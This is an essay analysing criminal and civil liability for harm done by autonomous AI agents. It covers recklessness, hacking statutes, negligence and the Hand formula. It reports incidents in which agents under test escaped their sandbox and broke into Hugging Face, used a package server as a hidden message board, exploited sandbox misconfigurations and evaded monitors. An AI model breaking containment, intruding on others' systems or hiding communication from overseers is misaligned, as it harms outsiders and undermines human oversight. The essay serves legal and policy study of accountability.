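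### Safeguards on language-model agents

For language-model agents, developers rely more on training, monitoring and restricted access. Training seems to have reduced destructive actions. In one test that *Reckless Agentic Behavior* cites, the failure rate fell from 25% for Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for the final version of Mythos Preview. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show what caused the improvement.

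Monitoring can stop an action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspicious, for agents under test. If an agent aggressively probes its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reviewed recent tests that had used its sandbox tools and found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden external resources. Models did use several configuration mistakes, but they did not compromise anything outside the sandbox. In METR's May study, monitors caught more than 80% of the misbehaviour in artificial scenarios but still missed a substantial share.

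OpenAI has also blocked live internet access during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic blocked it for its internal evaluations. This is probably the most dependable of these measures, but customers can't use it for agents that need the internet, such as a booking assistant that has to reach the gym's website.

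Clearer instructions are another option. Anthropic thinks some of its October failures might not have happened if the tasks had stated which systems the agent could use and what it could do in them. But it expects people to give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it combines several defences.

### Harm that nobody could have foreseen

Some harms would surprise even a careful developer. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) asks whether anyone is morally responsible for such harms. In one example, a well-run care home uses a robot to help residents stand up. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists.

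People usually hold someone responsible only if that person had enough control over what happened and knew enough about it. Neither the manager nor the robot's designers seem to meet those conditions. Some philosophers conclude that such cases leave a "responsibility gap", in which a machine has injured someone and no human is responsible.

Porter accepts that people may lack control and knowledge at the moment of harm but denies that this leaves a gap in responsibility. In Porter's view, responsibility comes from the choice to delegate the task to the machine, and it falls on those who put the system to work and those who designed and approved it for that purpose. The harm is attributable to them, meaning that it is a proper basis for judging their conduct, but they do not necessarily deserve blame. Porter would blame them if they were negligent, if they ignored moral values when assessing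 the risk, or if the purpose did not justify imposing that risk on others.

Even without blame, attributability gives the manager and the designers a reason, which a bystander would not have, to find out what went wrong, apologise and help Tom. This is a reply to the objection that attributability without blame achieves very little, because Tom's shoulders hurt just as much either way. Porter also connects the argument to a moral case for vicarious liability, in which one party pays for another's wrong.

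A more difficult objection is that part of the responsibility would trace back to users like Andrew, who delegated his gym bookings to an agent but knew far less about it than its developer did. Porter can answer that people who share responsibility need not be equally blameworthy. Booking a gym class is a reasonable purpose, but it justifies very little risk to strangers, and the developer was better placed to know how much risk there was.

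## Recklessness: knowing the risk and going ahead

To be reckless, a developer must have noticed the risk and gone ahead anyway. Foreseeability alone is not enough, because a harm can be foreseeable to a developer that never thought about it. If nobody wanted an AI agent to harm a stranger, a prosecutor would probably try to prove recklessness rather than intent.

### The American and English tests

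Under the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless about a result if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will occur. The disregard must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation.

*Conscious disregard* means that the defendant was aware of the risk in question. A general belief that software sometimes goes wrong is not enough.

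A risk can be *substantial* even if the harm is unlikely. In 1997 Nathan Hall, a ski-lift operator at Vail in Colorado, skied too fast down a steep slope after his shift and killed another skier. The lower courts dismissed a charge of reckless manslaughter, partly because they thought death had to be more likely than not. The Colorado Supreme Court disagreed in *People v. Hall* (2000). It held that courts must consider how serious the harm would be as well as how probable it is, so even a fairly small chance of killing someone can be a substantial risk.

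Whether a risk is *unjustifiable* depends on the reason for taking it. A surgeon may attempt an operation that will probably kill the patient if the patient would certainly die without it. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a friend for fun has no such justification for a one-in-six risk of death.

Recklessness requires a *gross departure*, so ordinary bad judgement is not enough. Jurors may think a defendant weighed the risk wrongly and still acquit, because many decent people would have made the same mistake.

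English law's shorter test dates from *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the flames to go out on the concrete. The fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. Under the rule at the time, a defendant who gave no thought to an obvious risk was reckless, even if he was too young to see it. The House of Lords abandoned that rule and quashed the boys' convictions. A defendant must now be aware of the risk, and taking it must be unreasonable in the circumstances as the defendant knows them. The risk need not be substantial, and taking it need not be a gross departure from reasonable conduct, so the English test is easier to meet as worded.

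Suppose an engineer restarts a test of hacking agents after a fault in the software that confines them. An engineer who is practically certain that the agents will get out acts knowingly. One who thinks they might well get out but restarts to meet a deadline acts recklessly. One who never considers the possibility is at most negligent, however obvious it was. The Code requires a gross departure for criminal negligence too, so carelessness that would make someone liable for compensation may not be enough for a conviction. When Hall stood trial, the jury convicted him of criminally negligent homicide rather than reckless manslaughter.

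### Two hundred strangers whom nobody can name

The line between recklessness and knowledge is harder to draw when a company takes a small risk many times. In the data-loss example, the maintenance company knows that its agent damages a stranger's data once in 50,000 tasks. Whether harm is practically certain depends on how much of the company's activity counts as one piece of conduct. The table assumes that every task carries the same risk, independent of the other tasks.

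| Conduct considered | Tasks | Expected harms | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 1 | 0.00002 | 0.002% |
| One day | 27,397 | 0.55 | 42% |
| One week | 191,781 | 3.8 | 98% |
| One month | 833,333 | 16.7 | Over 99.9999% |

The agent is the same in every row, but a court would find a remote risk if it considered single tasks, and would find that the company knew it was going to harm somebody if it considered a month of them. The Code defines knowledge by what a person's "conduct" will cause, but doesn't specify how to divide that conduct, such as by task or by month.

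In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed*, Kenneth Simons (2012) distinguishes statistical knowledge from individualised knowledge. A firm that takes on a large construction project has statistical knowledge, because it can predict that some workers will be hurt. Individualised knowledge is awareness that an act will harm a particular victim, and Simons argues that acting with it is normally much harder to justify. He defends the law's different treatment of the two, with qualifications, but thinks the difference is very hard to explain.

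Bridge builders in the 1930s expected about one death for every million dollars they spent, or about 35 deaths for the $35 million Golden Gate Bridge. Its chief engineer, Joseph Strauss, hung a safety net under the deck, which saved 19 men, but 11 workers died. Hardly anyone would say that Strauss knowingly killed them. A car company can likewise be sure that somebody will die in one of the million cars it sells next year. The Code treats knowingly causing death as murder, so both Strauss and the company could be guilty of murder if statistical knowledge were enough.

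Somebody who puts one poisoned bottle of medicine back on a shop's shelf is plainly a knowing killer, even though they don't know who will buy it. So not knowing who the victims will be can't be the whole explanation. A better one is that the poisoner does a single thing that is almost certain to kill, while the bridge builder and the maintenance company do many things, nearly all of which are harmless and most of which are worth doing.

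On this view, the maintenance company does not act with knowledge, and whether it is reckless depends mainly on whether taking the risk is justified. It is aware of the risk, which is substantial because losses total $400,000 a year, even if they average only four cents a task. Running the agent with safeguard A is hardly a gross departure from decent conduct, although 80 harms remain. Refusing safeguard A is worse, because the company would save $150,000 by leaving strangers with another $240,000 of losses. But a jury might see this as ordinary penny-pinching. If the safeguard cost only $1,500, it would be much easier to call the refusal reckless.

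The answer could also change as the company learns more. Suppose it discovers that all 200 harms come from 250 tasks of one unusual type. The yearly total is the same, but each of those tasks has an 80% risk of damaging a stranger's data, so the company would need an excellent reason to keep running them.

Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three teenagers died there in 1978, when a van hit their Ford Pinto from behind and the car caught fire. The relevant law had only recently taken effect, so the trial was largely about whether Ford had recklessly failed to warn owners or repair the car in the 41 days before the crash. The jury acquitted the company in 1980. For OpenAI, the corresponding period would be the two weeks between the alarm about its internal network on 27 June and the first compromise of Hugging Face on 11 July.

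### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (section 1030 of the federal criminal code). Its clauses require different mental states for different parts of an offence.

| Clause | What the defendant does | Mental state for that act | Result | Mental state for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accesses a computer without authorisation | Intention | Obtains information | None stated |
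| (a)(4) | Accesses a computer without authorisation | Knowledge, with intent to defraud | Furthers the fraud and obtains something of value | Covered by the intent to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Causes the transmission of a program or command | Knowledge | Damage | Intention |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accesses a computer without authorisation | Intention | Damage | Recklessness |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accesses a computer without authorisation | Intention | Damage and loss | None |

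Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system, so copying files without changing anything may not count.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see a plausible case against OpenAI under clause (a)(5)(B). They argue that running a highly capable model on hacking tasks, with its safeguards deliberately disabled and some access to the internet, could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk. That may be so, but recklessness is the standard only for the damage in this clause. The defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally, and a company can be very reckless about confining its agents without intending them to enter anyone's system.

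They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a federal court accepted that a carmaker might have had the necessary intent when its remote software update caused unintended damage. But Porsche had meant to access the car's system, and only the damage was accidental.

Victims can sue under the Act as well, but they usually need to have lost at least $5,000 within a year. The stranger at the gym would have lost far less than that. The Act also rules out civil claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, so a plaintiff who can prove only that a developer designed its agent carelessly has to sue under another law.

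Courts have begun to apply the Act to agents in civil cases. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser shopped for customers inside their password-protected Amazon accounts. The customers had supplied their passwords, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. A judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted an injunction, according to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026). The judge focused on the continued access after Amazon's refusal rather than on whether a person had directed each visit. As of July 2026, the injunction was on hold pending an appeal.

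Andrew's position in the gym case is different, since he was a legitimate customer and nobody had told him to keep his agent out. He gave a broad instruction to a capable agent. Alston & Bird suggest that in such cases a court may consider whether the intrusion was foreseeable enough for the user's decision to count as knowing participation. That seems a large step in a criminal case, because it would treat something Andrew failed to imagine as something he knew.

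### *United States v. Morris*

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in the network's security, and he meant the program to go unnoticed. It checked whether each machine already had a copy. Administrators could have kept it out by faking a positive answer, so Morris made it install another copy one time in seven even when the answer was yes. The program checked the same machines far more often than he had expected, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed. He and a friend sent out instructions for killing the program, but the clogged network delayed the message. Dealing with the program cost from $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

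Morris argued that he had not intended any damage, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991) a federal appeals court held that the government didn't have to prove intent to cause damage. In the version of the Act then in force, the word "intentionally" applied to the unauthorised access and not to the harm that followed. The court relied partly on the fact that Congress had dropped earlier wording that repeated the mental state before the harmful result. Morris also argued that he had permission to use some of the computers. The court answered that his program had exploited their mail and directory software in ways unrelated to its intended function. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Congress later divided the damage offence into the three levels shown in the table.

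Cohen and colleagues consider *Morris* useful guidance because the program spread and did damage without further direction from its creator. Morris and OpenAI also both had purposes that required no damage, and both took precautions that failed. OpenAI's agents used a package server as a message board and a way out, much as Morris's program misused the mail software.

But Morris wrote his program to enter computers that did not belong to him and was surprised only by the damage, whereas OpenAI did not expect the entry itself. Under *Morris*, prosecutors do not have to prove intent to cause damage under clauses like (a)(5)(C), but a case against OpenAI would fail because they could not prove that the company intended the access. The result could be different if a court attributed the agents' intentions to the company. The agents certainly meant to get in, and clause (a)(5)(C) would then require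 only that damage and loss followed.

### Could prosecutors charge OpenAI?

Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised. On 17 July OpenAI was still contacting Hugging Face as a customer to ask about its own data, which suggests that OpenAI did not yet know what its agents had done.

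An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the Act against people who use AI for illegal access, but the order can't remove the need to prove intent.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that the published reports on the breach would read like an indictment if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The comparison illustrates the legal gap but does not close it, because the replacement adds a person who meant to break in, and the actual case lacks one. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns in Stanciuc (2026), *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, that an agent might do what would be criminal if a person did it, and that "no one could be liable under current law."

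The same problem arises outside hacking. An article on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, describes a hypothetical case in which a struggling hospital tells an AI agent to maximise receipts without breaking the law, and the agent starts sending the government inflated bills. Health care fraud requires someone to act "knowingly and willfully", and the hospital's staff were at worst negligent. The hospital could be guilty as a corporation, but that normally depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees.

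Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that repeated incidents will change this. He said that only the first company could claim not to have known that its agents might behave this way, and that a later intrusion would be "at a minimum knowing". Mishcon de Reya also expects the next organisation to find it harder to plead ignorance. Kajunju's argument goes too far as a claim about knowledge, because a company can know what agents are able to do without being practically certain that they will do it in the next test. His argument is much more convincing about recklessness, which requires only awareness of a substantial risk.

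Ryan Calo, who co-directs the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, thinks a criminal case would probably fail. Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) quotes him as saying that a company would have to be "at least reckless", which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. That is a high bar for recklessness, close to what the Model Penal Code calls knowledge. Under the Code, a developer that saw a one-in-ten chance of a serious break-in and took it for no good reason could be reckless. Calo does think that similar incidents will be easier to prove foreseeable now that some have happened.

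If Congress made it a crime to recklessly let agents break into a stranger's system, a similar case would probably depend on a decision like OpenAI's restart of its tests on 7 July, after its staff had seen agents attack its internal systems. A prosecutor would have to show that whoever approved the restart was aware of a risk to outsiders. OpenAI denied that awareness when it explained that its incident leaders had missed the significance of the message board.

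Combining what different employees knew would not easily solve this. If one employee sees the risk and another, unaware of it, decides to continue, nobody has consciously disregarded it. The prosecution would have a stronger argument that the risk was unjustified, since the tests could have waited. OpenAI could cite the protections it had added to argue that its conduct was not a gross departure. A conviction would be possible on these facts, but far from certain.

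A civil suit under California law raises the same question about knowledge. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint relies on a state computer crime law that covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a system "or causes [it] to be accessed". The quoted phrase fits AI agents better than the federal wording does.

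AB 316 prevents OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted autonomously, but the plaintiff still has to prove that the company acted knowingly. This may be why the suit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

### The gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act

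Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap. Its basic offence requires the defendant to intend to secure access and to know that the access is unauthorised. The law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that the Act clearly covers negligence or recklessness in designing, confining or deploying an agent, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system should be an offence.

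Elsewhere in the Act, section 3 does cover unauthorised acts by a person who is reckless about impairing a computer's operation. Section 3ZA covers unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage, for example to human welfare or the economy, and recklessness about that damage is enough. Causing an act also counts as doing it, which could help prosecute a defendant who acted through software.

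However, both sections require the defendant to know that the act is unauthorised. A developer that believes its agents are still inside the test environment does not know that they are acting without authorisation outside it. Parliament, like Congress, treated recklessness as sufficient fault for the damage but not for the intrusion.

### The Senate hearing and the Hawley-Murphy bill

A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the problem on 30 September 2026, titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The chairman, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, compared agents to other products and said that if a company makes one "in a reckless kind of way" and it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, the company should be responsible (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators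 debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

Most of the other Republicans were more concerned about keeping up with China. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said voluntary commitments from companies would not be enough. The White House had announced one the day before, which President Trump called "morally binding". The administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as telling Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. That policy works only if existing law makes them liable.

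Ohm testified that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair practices could support civil cases, but that the need to prove intent might limit criminal ones. He also called for strict liability. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested Congress amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that consumers could sue developers and deployers over their agents' attacks. Since some victims can already sue under the Act, the change would help most if they no longer had to prove that a company intended the access. Chris Painter, METR's president, asked for more public disclosure of models' abilities and of incidents. Disclosure would make it harder for other developers to deny that they knew of the risk.

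On 1 October Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

Reports differ on what a prosecutor would have to prove about an operator. Roll Call, describing Hawley's plans before the announcement, refers to reckless deployment by users and reckless design by AI firms. Under that version, a deployer that consciously took a serious risk would be liable. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a more detailed report from Taiwan, describes operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause damage or loss. The prosecutor would then have to prove what the operator knew, which is harder, and a court would have to decide what it means for software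 to be reckless.

According to 葉, a developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack. This is a negligence standard, because "should have known" includes developers that never noticed the danger, and plaintiffs in ordinary accident claims also prove a failure to take reasonable precautions. The knowledge requirement would exclude few leading developers, because they measure their agents' hacking ability themselves, as OpenAI was doing when its agents escaped. Liability would therefore depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

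That is a low threshold for a crime, particularly as Murphy said executives could face prison, though it has some precedent. The article on Mondaq points out that legislatures could lower the mental state required for some crimes to negligence or gross negligence, and that company officers can already be guilty of misdemeanours under American food and drug law without personal fault. Requiring gross negligence would bring the developers' half of the bill closer to the "reckless design" that Hawley first described. It would still fill the gap in the present Act, because the developer would not need to have intended the access.

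Graham reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill (*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026), but LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to introduce it. In December 2026 it is still a proposal. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

### What the standard requires of developers

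To avoid recklessness, a developer has to act on the risks it knows about. Cohen and colleagues think a written risk analysis, like the one proportionality requires, can be an effective defence. But the same document proves that the company knew about the risk, so it helps only if the reasons in it are good. Alston & Bird recommend logging agents' permissions and actions, and rehearsing the response to a rogue agent with legal, security and engineering staff.

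Warnings must also reach the people who can act on them. After any containment failure, a developer could bar its staff from restarting a test until a named manager has read the incident report and explained in writing what will keep the agents away from outsiders. This would have been a sensible rule for OpenAI in early July. It would also make responsibility clearer, because the person who decided to take the risk would have known about it.

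One objection to the recklessness standard is that it rewards companies for not looking. Anthropic found its first three intrusions by searching its own transcripts. A rival that never searched might have had as many intrusions and known about none. If both companies then continued testing, a prosecutor would find it much easier to prove that Anthropic had consciously disregarded a risk than that the rival had.

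The usual reply is the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing what they deliberately avoided finding out. The US Supreme Court set out its requirements in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A Hong Kong company had copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The company met both requirements. Alston & Bird think the doctrine could become important where an organisation deploys highly capable agents and deliberately avoids asking how they get their results.

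Suppose a monitoring tool begins to flag connections to an outside server. A manager strongly suspects that the agents have broken into the server, and switches the tool off until the benchmark is finished. The manager could hardly claim afterwards not to have known. Another developer might decide the tool is too expensive, and so never suspect anything in particular. That developer would not be wilfully blind, because it had no suspicion to avoid confirming, and it would not be reckless either. A stranger harmed by its agents would need a rule based on what the developer should have noticed.

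## Negligence: failing to take reasonable care

Negligence is the default rule for accidental harm in American and English law. Under it, a developer can be liable for harm from a danger it never noticed but should have. The test is the same whether the harm was a means to the agent's goal or a side effect.

In an early American case, *Brown v. Kendall* (1850), George Kendall was using a stick to separate two fighting dogs when he swung it back over his shoulder and accidentally hit George Brown in the eye. The highest court in Massachusetts held that Brown could recover only if Kendall had failed to take ordinary care. Under this rule, people who take ordinary care while doing something lawful do not have to pay for accidents they cause.

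### The four elements

The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind that courts compensate.

The duty can extend to strangers. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposed snail. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes a duty to people it should realize its carelessness is likely to harm. American courts likewise presume that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care.

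A developer may owe a duty of care even when its agent, rather than the company, did the damage. The House of Lords considered a similar question in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). Seven boys from a borstal, a prison for young offenders, escaped from a camp on an island while the officers in charge were in bed. They took a yacht to get away and damaged another one. The Lords held that the Home Office could owe a duty to the second yacht's owner, because boys escaping from an island were very likely to take a boat. The boys acted deliberately, but the claim against the Home Office depended only on the officers' carelessness. OpenAI's position after its agents broke into Hugging Face is rather similar.

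American courts have begun to consider the duties of AI developers. According to the newsletter fathomai, the court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let a negligence claim proceed on the allegation that a chatbot's developers knew its risks and released it anyway. But that case concerns the death of a user, and a claim over harm to a stranger might be harder to win.

To prove causation, the plaintiff has to show that proper care would have made a difference. In an English case from the 1960s, a night watchman drank tea containing arsenic, and a hospital doctor told him to go home. The watchman died. The doctor should have examined him, but the hospital was not liable because he would have died anyway. Similarly, a developer's careless monitoring of its agent would not be the cause of a stranger's loss if the agent deleted the stranger's files too quickly for any monitor to stop it.

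### The Hand formula and the data-loss example

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and somebody on board could have called for help in time. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the seriousness of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Omitting the precautions is a breach if:

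*B* < *P* × *L*

In practice there are usually several possible precautions, so the marginal form of the test is more useful. It compares the cost of one further precaution with the further loss it would prevent:

Δ*B* < *P*<sub>0</sub>*L*<sub>0</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub>*L*<sub>1</sub>

Here Δ*B* is the extra cost, *P*<sub>0</sub>*L*<sub>0</sub> is the expected loss without the precaution, and *P*<sub>1</sub>*L*<sub>1</sub> is the expected loss with it. For the maintenance agent, which causes 200 harms of $2,000 each year without safeguards, the results are:

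| Further precaution | Extra cost per year | Harms prevented | Loss prevented | Is omitting it a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | $150,000 | 120 | $240,000 | Yes |
| Safeguard B, once A is in place | $300,000 | 50 | $100,000 | No |

Safeguard A lowers the combined cost of safeguards and losses from $400,000 to $310,000, and adding the second safeguard raises it to $510,000. Without the marginal form, the company could wrongly justify omitting A on the ground that the two safeguards together cost $450,000 and prevent only $340,000 of losses.

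The company has good reason to buy A, because it would otherwise owe $240,000 or more in damages. It may also need B as it grows. If B is software that costs $300,000 however many tasks the agent performs, then at 30 million tasks a year it would prevent 150 harms and pay for itself. Above that volume, leaving it out would be a breach, so a large developer could have to meet a higher standard than a small one running the same agent.

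With only A in place, the agent still harms 80 people a year, who lose $160,000 in all. None of them can recover damages, because the company took reasonable care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The alternative is strict liability.

The formula also gives a company's savings the same weight as a stranger's losses, which not every judge would accept. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing outside the ground. The House of Lords found the club not negligent, because balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years. But Lord Reid said that if the club could not play there without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all. On that approach, the price of safeguard B would matter less than whether the remaining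 risk was substantial, which again depends on whether a court considers one task or 10 million.

American judges usually tell juries only to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. Verdicts will therefore be less predictable than the table suggests, especially if a lawyer tells the jury that the company put a price on other people's data.

### Why carelessness is hard to prove

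Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, although the norms for all of these are still emerging. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, has argued that it is therefore too early to rely on existing tort law. Weil (2025) disputes this view in *The case for AI liability*.

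Courts do not need a settled custom to find a breach. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a weather warning, and the barges they were towing sank in a gale. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand, who also decided this case, held the owner liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI developers are quickly establishing customs. OpenAI and Anthropic have both blocked live internet access during internal evaluations, so a rival that allows it may have to explain why.

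Legislators could set the standard of care in advance and give developers who meet it some immunity from lawsuits, though a fixed standard might soon be out of date. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares this approach with tort liability and no-fault compensation, and calls for research into combining them.

Negligence is also hard to prove because much of the evidence is inside the company. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when design and safety decisions are hidden inside laboratories. But a company's decisions are easier to examine than its models. American plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question staff under oath before trial. By August 2026, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging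 Face breach. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their unsanctioned message board. A jury would not need to understand how a neural network works to decide whether a careful company would have noticed this activity.

The expense is a more serious obstacle. A stranger who has lost $2,000 cannot pay experts to study an agent's logs, and may not even know that an agent was responsible. Some victims could sue together, but only if they could find one another.

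### Herbosch on uncertain causation

Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that today's agents resemble ordinary products more than critics assume. Their developers can still be expected to use adequate data, guard against known risks and make the agents easier to oversee. Agents' unpredictability makes causation harder to prove, because the same harm might have happened even with proper care. Courts have dealt with similar uncertainty in medical cases, where nobody can know whether a patient would have recovered with the right treatment.

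Suppose the maintenance company carelessly omits safeguard A, and the agent harms 200 strangers. The safeguard would have saved 120 of them, but nobody can tell which ones. Civil courts normally require proof that the breach more likely than not caused the harm. Since the probability is 60% for each victim, all 200 might recover in full, and the company would pay $400,000 for a breach that caused $240,000 of harm. If the safeguard would have saved only 80 people, the probability would be 40% and none of the victims would recover anything.

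Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical cases, under which each victim receives their loss multiplied by the probability that the breach caused it. Each victim would receive $1,200 if the safeguard would have saved 120 people, and $800 if it would have saved 80. In either case, the company's total payment would equal the harm it caused.

Many American states accept this rule in medical cases, but courts have seldom extended it to other accidents. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to apply it even to a cancer patient whose doctor's mistake had reduced his chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The European Union considered a presumption of causality for victims of AI harm, but did not adopt it. Herbosch accepts that without such tools victims bear the burden themselves and developers have less incentive to prevent harm. The argument is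 therefore that existing law can cope once courts or legislators adjust it, which is weaker than claiming that it already does.

### Inferring fault from the event

A plaintiff can sometimes prove carelessness without knowing exactly what went wrong. Anat Lior told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that without access to the underlying data. Lawyers call this kind of inference *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in a Liverpool street. He could not prove what the warehouse's staff had done, but the court held that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless.

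American courts traditionally allow an inference of negligence if the event does not ordinarily happen without negligence, the defendant controlled whatever caused it, and the plaintiff did not contribute to it. Hugging Face could argue all three points well. Agents under test should not ordinarily turn up in another company's production systems, and OpenAI controlled the test. OpenAI's best reply would be that its agents used previously unknown software flaws, which even a careful company might have missed.

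The inference is weaker in the data-loss example. Suppose five companies run identical agents, and one of them omits safeguard A. The careless company causes 200 harms a year, and the four careful ones together cause 320. About 62% of the victims would have lost their data to a company that had done nothing wrong, so the loss alone would be poor evidence of negligence. In the gym booking, the model's developer, Peter Steinberger, Andrew and the booking software's supplier each controlled only part of what happened, so a court might infer that somebody was careless without being able to tell who.

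### The limit on recovering purely financial loss

Negligence law protects people's bodies and physical property much better than it protects their income. As a rule, a plaintiff can recover a financial loss only if it results from injury to their own person or property.

In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), a contractor's workers carelessly cut the electricity cable to a factory that was melting steel. The factory's owner recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that batch. It could not recover the £1,767 it would have made from four more batches while the power was off, because that loss did not depend on the damaged metal. The California Supreme Court reached a similar result in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), which businesses brought after a huge leak drove away their customers. Courts limit recovery in this way mainly because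 one careless act can cost thousands of people money, often in amounts nobody could estimate beforehand.

Much of the damage AI agents do may fall under this rule. If an agent overloads a server, a shop that depends on the server may lose a day's sales without losing any property. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, gives the example of someone who loses potential earnings because an agent made them miss a job opportunity. As far as anyone knows, the stranger at the gym did not even lose money.

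Lost data is harder to classify. An agent that wipes a disk has changed a physical object, but the disk still works. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the English Court of Appeal held that a company could not keep a customer's electronic database as security for an unpaid bill, because a database is not tangible property. In insurance disputes, American courts have disagreed about whether losing data counts as physical damage. A victim probably has a stronger claim if the agent destroyed the only copy of valuable files than if it made them unavailable for an afternoon.

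If a court treated the losses in the data-loss example as purely financial, even the victims of a clear breach of duty would get nothing. Omitting safeguard A would still be careless under the Hand formula, but the company would have no financial reason to buy it.

The rule has exceptions, particularly where the defendant has taken on responsibility for the plaintiff's finances, but these rarely help strangers. The rule also applies mainly to carelessness. A victim who can prove an intentional wrong, such as fraud, can usually recover financial losses, so whether anyone intended the harm can matter again in claims over data and services.

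### Dividing responsibility

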